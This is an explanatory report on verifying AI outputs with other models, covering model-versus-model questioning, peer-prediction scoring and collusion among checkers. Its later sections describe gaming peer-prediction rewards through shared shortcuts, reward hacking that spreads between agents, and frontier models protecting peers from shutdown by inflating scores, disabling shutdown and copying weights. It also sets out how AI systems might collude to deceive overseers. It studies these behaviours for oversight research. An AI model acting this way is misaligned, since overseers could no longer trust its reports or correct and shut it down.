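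Guan and colleagues use rewinding to make this more efficient. The model first commits to a record of every opinion or lookup and how they lead to the result. Before each question about the record, the verifier restores the model to the point at which it made that commitment, so no answer can depend on the other questions. If the result is false, more than a known share of the recorded opinions must be wrong. If that share is 30%, the chance that a random sample of 80 opinions includes no wrong ones is less than one in a trillion.

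Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on a majority vote over as many as 67 million verdicts from an image classifier. The verifier looked up only about 80 of them. The prover, an ordinary program, took about 60 times as long as computing the vote directly. They acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated this majority equally well by sampling about 80 verdicts itself, with no prover. The experiment therefore shows that the protocol runs, but not that it can check the sort of work people give to language models.

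### When one language model questions another

Experiments with language models use this kind of questioning but lack the guarantees. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. One model made a factual claim, and an examiner model questioned it, followed up on its answers for up to five turns, and then decided whether the claim was correct. In two of the three set-ups, the same model filled both roles.

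When ChatGPT examined its own claims three times and took the majority verdict, it rejected 76% to 84% of the false ones, depending on the dataset. Asking it whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36%. On the dataset with the most errors, 46% of ChatGPT's claims were true before the examination, and the reported rates imply that about 82% of the claims it accepted were true.

This was closer to questioning one suspect at length than two separately, because the examined model could see its original claim and its earlier answers. Many questions were also predictable. In about 60% of the examinations that Cohen and colleagues read closely, the examiner asked at least one question that only rephrased the claim.

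In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the other model had given wrong answers to supporting questions. For example, it stated that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six) and gave the same answer when questioned. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may have learned a consistent set of false facts.

The researchers also had the models make up false answers on purpose. ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of its own inventions, a higher share than of its genuine mistakes. This may be because a model that has invented an answer still gives true answers to related questions, which expose the invention. But some inventions were absurd, such as placing Fontenay in Antarctica, and nobody had told the model to defend them. A model trying to deceive would probably be much harder to catch.

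In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested newer models on multiple-choice questions. One model chose an answer and supported it with three to five separate statements. A second model could accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the weakest statement. The exchange could last up to 12 turns. The researchers treated an answer as reliable only if the second model accepted it and the first had never changed it.

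The table shows how often wrong and right answers passed, calculated from their results. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam covers expert knowledge more broadly. The last column gives the factor by which passing multiplies the odds that an answer is right.

| Answering model / questioner | Questions | Wrong answers that passed | Right answers that passed | Effect on odds |
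|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 / itself, must challenge once | GPQA | 20 of 42 (48%) | 104 of 156 (67%) | × 1.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 24 of 46 (52%) | 128 of 152 (84%) | × 1.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5, must challenge once | GPQA | 13 of 40 (33%) | 116 of 158 (73%) | × 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 2 of 44 (5%) | 83 of 154 (54%) | × 12 |
| GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | Last Exam | 39% | 67% | × 1.7 |
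| Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | Last Exam | 33% | 23% | × 0.7 |

The strictest questioner, GPT-5.4-mini, gave by far the strongest evidence, although the factor of 12 rests on only two errors. Nearly half of the right answers also failed its questioning. That may be acceptable if a person or a stronger model can review every failed answer, but not if the system has to answer every question itself.

A separate questioner seems to help even when it is the weaker model. When Sonnet played both parts in a single response, it accepted every answer until Sedoc and colleagues required at least one challenge. Even then, it accepted more of the wrong answers than Haiku did as a separate questioner under the same rule. Each case had only about 40 wrong answers, so the difference could be due to chance.

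On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku approved a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, so an answer it approved was more likely to be wrong than one it didn't. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged statements on subjects it knew a little about and accepted those it couldn't assess. Their paper describes this reversal as a warning sign that needs no answer key, but they needed the correct answers to detect it. A developer without an answer key would see only that Haiku accepted some answers and not others.

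### Separate copies that agree

A developer can also test for consistency by asking several copies of a model the same question without letting them see one another's answers. Sedoc and colleagues did this with eight samples from Sonnet 4.6. All eight agreed on 130 of the 165 questions that the majority got right and on 12 of the 33 that it got wrong, so full agreement multiplied the odds that the majority answer was right by about 2.2. An approval from Haiku multiplied the odds by almost the same amount when Haiku had to challenge at least once.

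The two methods mostly missed different errors. Haiku's questioning flagged 8 of the 12 wrong answers on which all the samples agreed, and the samples disagreed on 9 of the 13 wrong answers that Haiku passed. Of the 107 answers that passed both tests, 96.3% were right. Combining the methods therefore seems better than using either alone, at least on questions of this kind.

Agreement between separate copies is weaker evidence than the colouring test might suggest. In that test, the matching rounds only force the provers to settle on one list of colours. The rounds about connections show whether that list breaks the rule. If the verifier asked only matching questions, two provers who always said "red" would pass every round.

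For most questions people ask language models, no rule links the answer to another answer that the questioner could compare it with. This is the case, for example, when two copies of a coding agent both say that a payments library rounds half a cent up. Gorbett and colleagues' test with opposite claims supplies a simple rule of this kind, but it misses consistent errors.

A questioner has more to cross-check when the work has more internal structure. For example, it could ask one copy for a company's total spending in March and another for each March invoice, then compare the total with the sum of the invoices. This would expose a total that the first copy had made up.

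Copies of a model can tell the same false story without rehearsing it together, as suspects would have to, because they learned the same thing. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a model repeats whenever it answers the same question. As models got larger, their inconsistent errors became much rarer, but these repeated errors stayed about as common or became more so. All four types of error detector in the study struggled with the repeated errors. If this pattern continues, checking a model against its own copies will miss a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

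More rounds of questioning may not help either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees for people questioning language models assumed an idealised verifier and independent rounds. In the colouring test, every round has at least a 1/12 chance of exposing the provers because the verifier chooses its questions at random. When one language model questions another, the chance depends on what the questioner knows, so a questioner that knows too little to doubt a false statement in the first round probably won't doubt it in later rounds.

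A different model may have information the first one lacks. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that different models often repeat different errors, and that a detector caught many more of these repeated errors when it also used a second model's internal activity.

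## Scoring models by how well their answers predict each other

Peer prediction scores each answer by how much it helps predict the other answers. The aim is to reward a checker for reporting a fault it has found.

The idea comes from research on product reviews. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) wanted to reward people for honest ratings that nobody could verify. Paying raters for agreeing with each other can penalize honesty. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and customers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. A customer who has a bad experience should still think the next customer has a 54% chance of a good one. If she is paid for agreeing, she'll report a good experience. Code reviewers could face the same problem, because faults are usually rare and a reviewer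 who finds one may still expect the next reviewer to approve the change.

Miller and colleagues instead have the website turn each report into a prediction about the next rater's report. The rater's score is the logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to what the next rater reported. If a customer honestly reports a bad experience, the website predicts a 54% chance that the next rater will report a good one, which matches her own estimate. If she falsely reports a good experience, the prediction rises to 71%, which she knows is too high. Her expected score is −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she isn't. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, since each rater does best by being honest if the others are.

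A common version for AI models subtracts what an observer could have predicted anyway:

score = log P(target | source) − log P(target)

The *source* is the answer being scored, and the *target* is another model's answer. The subtraction gives a score of zero to a source with no predictive value. It doesn't change the incentives of the model that wrote the source, because that model can't affect the second term.

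### Two models and a shared habit

Suppose two models answer yes/no questions, and "yes" is correct for half of them. Each model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. Before seeing the first model's answer, an observer gives the second model a 50% chance of giving either answer. After seeing it, the observer gives 68% to the same answer and 32% to the opposite one. The score is log(0.68/0.50) = 0.31 when the models agree and log(0.32/0.50) = −0.45 when they don't, which averages 0.066 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms).

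If one model changes its behavior while the observer still expects honesty, its average score falls to −0.07 when it answers at random and to −0.21 when it gives the opposite of what it believes. The table shows the scores if both models change their behavior together and the observer learns from their past answers what to expect.

| What both models do | How often they agree | Average score (nats) |
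|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 68% | 0.066 |
| Answer at random | 50% | 0 |
| Always answer "yes" | 100% | 0 |
| Give the opposite of what they believe | 68% | 0.066 |
| Follow an irrelevant feature of the question | 100% | 0.69 |

Always answering "yes" scores zero because the observer could have predicted it. In the last row, the models might answer "yes" whenever the question has an even number of words. If half the questions do and the observer hasn't noticed the rule, the first model's answer raises the probability of the second model's answer from 50% to 100%. The score is log 2 = 0.69, more than ten times what honest answers score, even though the models' answers contain no information about what is true.

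This is consistent with the theorems showing that honesty is the highest-scoring equilibrium, because they assume that each model bases its report only on its own private answer. Reporting, distorting or hiding that answer can't add information about the other model's answer (a result called the *data processing inequality*), so no distortion scores higher than honesty. Counting words breaks the assumption by giving both models a second, shared piece of information. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, state the assumption as "no shared coins". They acknowledge that resistance to gaming may not bring quality if models add "shared but unhelpful overlap".

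Shared mistakes raise the score in a similar way, even without any attempt to cheat. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, each model is still right 80% of the time, but they now agree 84% of the time and score 0.25 nats. Two models with independent errors would each have to be right 91% of the time to score as high.

### Asking each model to predict the others

To turn a report into a prediction, Miller and colleagues' website has to know how often good and bad products produce good experiences. Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian Truth Serum*, published in 2004, avoids this by asking each respondent for an answer and an estimate of how many others will give each answer. Respondents earn points for accurate estimates, and their answers score well if they are more common than the group predicted:

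score for an answer = log(actual share / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. Honest answers score higher because a respondent's own view is some evidence that others share it, so people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people do.

Suppose a large group of models like those in the example above answers one question, and the correct answer is "yes". About 80% say "yes", and each of them should predict that 68% of the group will say the same. The other 20% should predict that only 32% will say "yes". The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 58.5%, so "yes" scores log(0.80/0.585) = 0.31, while "no" scores −0.62. If 80% of the models had given the wrong answer instead, that answer would have scored 0.31. The method rewards models for reporting what they believe, which doesn't help when most of them believe the same wrong answer.

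Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, 2026) used the Bayesian Truth Serum to reduce *sycophancy*, the habit of adapting answers to what a user seems to believe, in a small open model, SmolLM3-3B. They gave the model true/false questions along with a user's opinion, sampled 64 responses to each question, and scored the responses against one another without using the correct answers. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%.

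The user's opinion was available to all 64 responses, so they could have coordinated on it, but in this experiment training moved the model away from it. Mytsyk and colleagues also prove that, in a very large group, no shared rule for turning private beliefs into answers earns a higher information score (the part of the reward that depends on the answer) than honesty. Always giving the opposite of one's belief earns the same score, but they argue that training is unlikely to produce that strategy because the model starts out mostly honest and any mixture of the two strategies earns less.

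The protection is weaker than it sounds. A group's scores always sum to zero in this set-up, so a group that coordinates loses nothing as a whole. If every response gives the same answer and confidently predicts it, they all score zero, and the scores provide no signal for changing the model. Two of the training runs collapsed onto a single answer in this way. One had dropped the reward for accurate predictions, and the other used a different base model. Before the collapse is complete, a group of matching answers can even earn a positive score, because they are more common than predicted.

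### A weak model that scores stronger ones

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to long written answers. A third model, the *expert*, reads three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, then a new question with the source's answer. The researchers calculate the probability the expert gives to the target's exact answer, then repeat the calculation without the source's answers. Each participant takes a turn as source and as target for every other participant.

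The first theorem covers experts and participants who start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. The second theorem allows those beliefs to differ, as they would for models with different training. Honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts, all drawn from the same population. A lie that exploits one expert's mistaken beliefs gains less when many experts contribute to the score. Neither theorem covers the models that count words, because both rest on the same assumption about private answers.

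Qiu and colleagues tested the method in training with 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer those with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters, this second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly did.

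Three of the four participants giving answers had not been told to deceive, so an answer might have scored well just by resembling the majority. Qiu and colleagues tested this in their evaluation experiments by using models from different families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. The method still worked, and it gave similar results for a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

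Surprisingly, scores separated honest from deceptive answers better when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction worked well even when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror listening to an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, but a weak one has to rely on the informant, so the informant's honesty makes more difference to how well the weak juror does.

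This explanation is plausible, but the effect doesn't follow from the theorems. By Bayes' rule, two answers make each other more predictable by exactly the same amount. If only two models took part, an expert with consistent probabilities would therefore give them the same score, even if one was lying. Qiu and colleagues found that the honest model usually scored higher, so the difference must come from something about how language models predict text.

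This scoring method doesn't always favor the honest model. When an expert with 0.36 billion parameters scored two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions. When a 3-billion-parameter expert scored copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, the honest copy scored higher on only 44%. With one 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copy scored higher more often when the copies had 1.5 billion parameters (81%) than when they were the expert's size (74%), which is the opposite of the main trend.

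Correctness is harder to measure this way than honesty. In a separate comparison, scores from an expert with 0.5 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.19 with whether answers were right. For a 7-billion-parameter expert the correlation was −0.16, so correct answers tended to score slightly lower, while for a judge of the same size it was 0.24. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer would need some questions with known answers to find out whether an expert could be trusted on a given subject, and Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing experts this way.

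### When the deceivers are not outnumbered

In tests described in the same paper's appendix, with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three of the four were deceptive, the deceptive models scored better than the honest ones.

The symmetry of the score helps explain this. When one model in four is deceptive, no other model gives answers like its own, while each honest model has two others that answer similarly. When two are deceptive, a consistent expert would favor whichever pair predicted each other better, which would not necessarily be the honest pair. The expert with 0.36 billion parameters did better. It generally favored honesty when two of the four models were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three were. Even then, a deceptive model would on the whole have raised its score by switching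 to honesty.

Each of these deceivers was told to give convincing false answers, but they had no agreed rule to follow, so they weren't fully colluding. The paper leaves guarantees against collusion to future research. The expert has some protection against agreed rules because it reads the question. If two models answered "yes" to every question about chemistry, an expert that spotted the pattern could predict the target's answer without the source's help, and the source would earn no reward. A rule that the participants can follow but the expert can't work out would still earn a reward. Weak experts would probably miss more of these rules, which is a reason not to choose the weakest one available just because it resists ordinary deception.

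### Comparing answers across many questions

*Multi-task* mechanisms are meant to remove the reward for empty agreement by comparing answers to different questions. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh introduced the idea in 2013. A model earns a point if it agrees with a peer on a question they both answered, and loses a point if its answer to one question matches the peer's answer to an unrelated one. The honest models from the example above agree on 68% of shared questions and match on 50% of unrelated ones, so they earn 0.18 points on average. Models that always answer "yes" match every time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing.

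*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended this to questions with more than two answers. Under its Correlated Agreement mechanism, no equilibrium scores higher than honesty, and honesty scores strictly higher than any strategy that avoids the work of finding an answer. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that the designer has to know which pairs of answers tend to occur together. A version by Shnayder and colleagues instead learns this from reports on many questions.

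Models that count words defeat this mechanism too. They agree on every shared question but match on only half of the unrelated ones, so they earn 0.5 points. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), who were interested in students grading one another's essays, made this objection in general form in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. A student can read an essay carefully or glance at its length and formatting, and everyone who glances sees the same thing. The guarantees for multi-task mechanisms assume that each grader has only one piece of information about each essay.

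Gao and colleagues prove that a mechanism using only the graders' reports, without information about how the graders' information is distributed, cannot guarantee that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward. Such a mechanism can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length. If careful reading takes effort and glancing doesn't, there are always situations where every grader would be better off if they all glanced.

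### Whether peer prediction improves on spot checks

The usual remedy is to check some reports against a trusted evaluation, such as a teaching assistant's grade. Gao and colleagues compared two ways of paying for the unchecked reports, a peer-prediction score and a flat payment that does not depend on the report. They found that peer prediction requires more checks than the flat payment, and they expected many readers to assume the opposite.

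Suppose a developer gives a model one point when a checked answer is right, and answering honestly takes effort equivalent to 0.03 points. Honest models are right 80% of the time and models that count words are right 50% of the time, so honesty earns an average of 0.3 more points per checked question. If unchecked answers all receive the same score, checking 10% of the questions is enough to make honesty worthwhile, whatever the other models do. If unchecked answers receive the multi-task score instead, models that count words together gain 0.32 points over honest ones on each unchecked question. The developer would then have to check about 56% of the questions for the models to do better by all being honest.

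The general theorem states that flat pay never requires more checks than peer prediction to achieve this. Under mild conditions, it applies to every mechanism the researchers knew of that works with small groups and needs no prior knowledge of how reports are distributed. It does not cover Prelec's original method, because that method's guarantee requires infinitely many respondents.

The theorem concerns what is needed to make honesty the most rewarded option for the whole group. If the other models are already honest, the multi-task score in this example needs no checks, because a lone model that counts words gets nothing from it, while an honest one gets 0.18 points. A flat reward without checks would give the models no reason to make an effort. The choice therefore depends on whether the models are likely to find a shared shortcut. Mytsyk and colleagues' main result suggests that a model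 trained to be helpful may stay honest, but their two failed runs show that training can also end in empty agreement. The evidence from people is also mixed. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

A different score can reduce the reward for a shortcut without removing it. Robertson and Koyejo ask a language model whether two responses are about the same source. Their score is the rate at which the model recognises real pairs minus the rate at which it wrongly links mismatched ones. When they altered responses to mislead the evaluator, this method still told faithful pairs from problematic ones, scoring 0.70 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Model judges that rated quality scored 0.54 to 0.67. In the yes/no example, an ideal version of this measure gives 0.18 for honesty and 0.5 for counting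 words. The shortcut therefore scores less than three times as high as honesty, compared with more than ten times as high under the logarithmic score.

Another reply is to combine peer prediction with spot checks by arranging graders in a tree, as Luca de Alfaro and colleagues proposed for student graders in 2015. Teachers check the students at the top, and peer prediction compares each lower layer with the one above it. If the top layer has enough reason to be honest, then so does the next, and so on down the tree, which makes honesty the only equilibrium. Graders have to know which layer they are in. Gao and colleagues' comparison treats all graders alike, so it doesn't cover this design.

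Gao and colleagues also assumed that the chance of a check doesn't depend on the reports. They suggest that letting it depend on them might make empty agreement easier to detect. For example, a developer could check more answers when two models agree more often than their known accuracy would explain. In the yes/no example, the expected agreement is 68%, so agreement on nearly all questions would be a reason to look up the answers.

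## When checkers have reason to cover for each other

A reward for honest reports works only if it is worth more to the checker than staying silent. Economists have studied this problem in firms and public agencies since the 1980s. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) analysed organisations in which a *principal* wants a job done, an *agent* does it, and a *supervisor* reports on the agent but may take a bribe.

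### The price of silence

The University of Oslo's *Lecture 4 Decentralization* sets out a simple version of the model. For example, suppose a buyer hires a contractor for a job that may need $100 of extra materials. The buyer can't tell whether it does, so he pays the extra $100 unless an inspector proves that the job doesn't need the materials. The inspector sometimes finds proof. She can hide it but can't forge it, which makes it *hard information*.

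Proof would cost the contractor $100, so he would pay up to $100 to suppress it. But a bribe is usually worth less to the person who takes it than to the person who pays it, because they have to disguise it and might get caught. If each dollar is worth only 60 cents to the inspector, the contractor's best offer is worth $60 to her, and the buyer can beat it by paying just over $60 for each proof. In general, collusion doesn't pay if

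reward for a true report > k × T

where T is the most that the supervised party would pay for silence, and k is the share of that value that reaches the supervisor.

In this example, the buyer keeps nearly $40 of every $100 that the inspector saves him. If bribes lost no value, he would have to pay her the full $100, and inspections would save him nothing. Making side deals harder therefore helps even if the buyer never catches one, because it lowers the reward he has to offer.

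The effect of collusion also depends on the kind of information the checker reports. In *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, Kessler (2000) studied a supervisor who monitors an agent's effort, and showed that possible collusion leaves the principal no worse off if the supervisor's report is hard information, meaning evidence that others can verify. A code reviewer's report is hard information if it includes an input that makes the program crash, but not if it only gives an overall mark out of ten. Rewarding the reviewer for low marks would encourage false accusations, much as Kenton and colleagues' critics learned to invent errors.

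An agent can also pay a supervisor to stop looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from paying the supervisor to misreport what it found. A deal not to look would be especially hard to detect in an AI reviewer, because a reviewer that skims the code has no findings it could be caught hiding. Its approvals look like those of a reviewer that isn't very good.

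Language models have no obvious use for money, but they could bribe each other with leniency. One model could approve another's faulty work and have its own approved later. A shared goal could have the same effect. If both models want a faulty change to go through, the checker benefits from staying silent, and the two don't have to hide an exchange or enforce a promise. To get the checker to report the fault, the developer then has to offer a reward that the checker values more than the goal.

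A model's reward is usually a score it receives during training. Once a developer deploys the model and stops training it, these rewards describe its behaviour only if training has left it acting as though it valued them.

### Partners who meet again

Tirole's model treats the side deal as a contract the two parties can enforce. AI systems that trade favours have no such contract, so each has to rely on the other's interest in future favours.

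Suppose two models review each other's work repeatedly. Each earns b in every round in which both stay silent about the other's faults. A model that reports its partner earns r once and nothing afterwards, because the partner stops covering for it. If the chance of another round is always δ, continued silence is worth b + δb + δ²b + …, which adds up to b/(1 − δ). Silence therefore holds if

δ ≥ 1 − b/r

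With b = 1 and r = 5, the models can keep silent about each other if the chance of meeting again is at least 80%. At 80%, they interact for five rounds on average, so the average total value of the favours equals the reward for one report.

Even under this condition, the models may not collude. If each expects the other to report, reporting is the best choice for both, however often they meet. Collusion requires both to stay silent, which might happen if both start out lenient.

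The table shows how a developer could make silence less attractive. It assumes a 90% chance of another round, with b = 1 and r = 5 unless stated otherwise.

| Arrangement | Value of silence | Value of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner every round | 10 | 5 |
| Partner drawn at random from ten models | 1.9 | 5 |
| Random partner, but all ten know who has reported | 10 | 5 |
| Same partner, who traces a report 30% of the time | 10 | 11.3 |
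| Same partner, reward raised to 12 | 10 | 12 |

Random pairing works because a model that reports one partner loses only that partner's future favours. After the current round, a pair can expect to meet only 0.9 more times, instead of nine. This advantage disappears if the other models learn which model reported and refuse to cover for it. They could easily learn this from review comments in a shared code repository.

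Anonymity removes the threat of retaliation. In the fourth row, a model that reports gains 5 and has a 70% chance of keeping favours worth another 9. It has reason to stay silent only if its partner can trace at least 44% of reports. Hiding who wrote the work also makes it harder to return a favour, although Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that some models can recognise their own writing.

Raising the reward helps less when two models work together for a long time. At a 99% chance of meeting again, the reward r would have to exceed 100. The checker's incentive also depends on the expected reward, so if people confirm only half of all true reports, a nominal reward of 5 is worth 2.5. When the models share a goal, the measures other than the reward do little, because the checker benefits from silence even if it will never meet the other model again.

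### Copies of one model

Two copies of a model may cover for each other without exchanging favours. They have the same parameters, so if training has made one inclined to overlook a certain kind of misconduct, the other will be too, and pairing copies at random wouldn't help.

Copies might also reason that they should both stay silent. Suppose two copies review each other once, and both have something to hide. Reporting adds 5 to a copy's payoff, and being reported subtracts 10. Each copy gets 5 more by reporting, whatever the other does. But if both report, each loses 5, and if both stay silent, neither loses anything.

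Under *causal decision theory*, a copy considers only what its choice will cause, so it should report, since it can't affect the other's decision. Under *evidential decision theory*, it also treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. If the two choose alike 90% of the time, silence has an expected value of −1 and reporting −4, and silence looks better whenever that rate is above 75%. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and it isn't clear which one a trained model would follow, if either. Keeping the copies apart wouldn't prevent this kind of coordination, just as it doesn't stop models from following a shared rule under peer prediction.

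A model can be lenient toward its own work without following a strategy. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models acting as monitors rate the same action more favourably when the context implies they took it themselves. According to the paper, this is unlikely to have the same cause as deliberate collusion. The result is similar, though, because the monitor approves something it would have flagged in another model's work.

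### Many different systems

Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 and 2022 that people can prevent collusion even among extremely capable AI systems. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument as a question of what would make collusion "a losing strategy for even the most self-interested superintelligent AI". Drexler answers that collusion becomes harder as systems differ more in their abilities, knowledge, situations and roles. A developer can choose all of these, for example by assigning some systems to find faults in the others' answers.

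A larger group can make a cover-up less likely because a single honest report can expose everyone. If each of 20 systems would stay silent with probability 95%, and their choices are independent, all 20 stay silent only 36% of the time. If they are copies that always choose alike, they all stay silent 95% of the time. A large group therefore helps only if its systems differ enough that they don't always choose alike.

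Critics reply that the plan depends on very capable systems settling for an outcome that is worse for all of them. If 20 systems would each gain by deceiving the people in charge, they have a strong reason to find a way to do so that those people may not foresee. They might not need to communicate, because each could predict the others' behavior, then cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same.

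AI systems could have reason to cover for each other even without similar goals. Suppose two of them each want control of the same resource, and honest reports would leave both with nothing. If they deceive their overseers and then flip a coin for the resource, each has a 50% chance of getting it, so both would prefer deception to honesty. Only systems with exactly opposed goals would have nothing to gain from such a deal, and nobody knows how to train goals that precisely.

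One answer is that the systems would also have to trust each other to honour the coin flip. The stronger one could ignore the result, and an alliance that both expect to collapse is less attractive. But it might still last long enough to defeat the people relying on their reports. Drexler also questions whether useful AI systems need to be agents with long-term goals. A system that answers bounded questions may have nothing to gain from an alliance.

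Neither side has a general proof. Some conceivable groups of very capable systems would collude and others wouldn't, so the dispute is largely about which kind training will produce. Drexler's case seems stronger for a large group with varied roles and little shared history than for two debaters that face each other repeatedly. It is also weaker if different companies' models turn out to be alike. Kohli and others found that these models' errors overlap a good deal, but that doesn't show that the models share goals.

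### Cheating that spreads between agents

Experiments can show whether today's models go along with one another's misconduct, but they can't settle what much more capable systems would do. Models that go along may be pursuing a goal, imitating an example, or role-playing, which means continuing the story their prompt suggests. Experimenters can easily confuse these with simple obedience, so *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) compares agents that collude when told to with agents that refuse the same instruction.

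*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions prohibited writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents cheated if they passed the faulty test anyway, usually by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

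Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic system labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

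Most of these results can be explained without a shared goal. Vaid offers two explanations: agents treat the "accepted" label as permission, and the cheat shows them a method. The evidence for permission is good. When Vaid gave single agents only a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Seeing a working method probably also mattered, since 68% still copied.

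Loyalty to teammates seems a less likely explanation. Agents cheated about as often when the cheater endorsed the cheat in a chat message (53 of 84) as when there was no message (54 of 84). A warning from an honest agent reduced the number to 18. Cheating also rarely carried over beyond the conversation that prompted it. When agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated on it if the first problem's record contained an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if that record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

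The experiment most relevant to checking had gpt-5.6-luna review submissions. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, even though agents running the same model often cheated. The model's willingness to copy cheats therefore didn't extend to approving them. These cheats were fairly obvious and the reviewer had nothing to gain from leniency, so the result doesn't rule out collusion when cheats are harder to spot or the reviewer benefits from approving them.

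Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat copied it, almost always despite a "rejected" label. An approval does more damage, since 82% of agents cheated despite a warning once a cheat had been labelled as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. The earlier calculations treated the share of bad work as fixed, but in a team that learns from approved work, one mistaken approval can raise that share. Vaid suggests labelling code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

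Results also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates may not apply to other work.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case in a Google DeepMind mathematics project. One agent found that it could make an unproven theorem trivially true by redefining the symbols in it, without changing its text. The platform saved accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick and reused it. According to tbreak, the group "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes.

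About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the fake proofs, warning others, filing complaints or refusing to take part, but they had no way to stop the cheating. Their objections are evidence against a general tendency to keep quiet about other agents' misconduct. By contrast, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, no agent is known to have tried to report the others in the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. This may be because only agents already looking for ways to cheat were likely to find the message board where they shared methods.

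### Models that protect a peer

In other experiments, a model judges a second model that will be shut down if it fails. Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. Nobody told the models to protect the other model, but all eight sometimes did, by raising its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism, behaving differently when they thought nobody was watching, or copying its *weights* (the parameters that make up a model) to another server.

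*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up from the same group, describes the set-up in detail. In one scenario, a fictional company asks the model to score 20 answers from another agent. Company policy is to shut down any agent that averages below 80%, and the answers deserve a lower score. The model also reads a memory file about 47 rounds of games in which it and the other agent could cooperate or exploit each other. The file gives the other agent a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Potter and colleagues measured how much more often the model gave a passing score when the policy mentioned shutdown than when it didn't.

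In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. An open refusal obstructs the task but doesn't create false assurance, because the developer knows that no evaluation took place.

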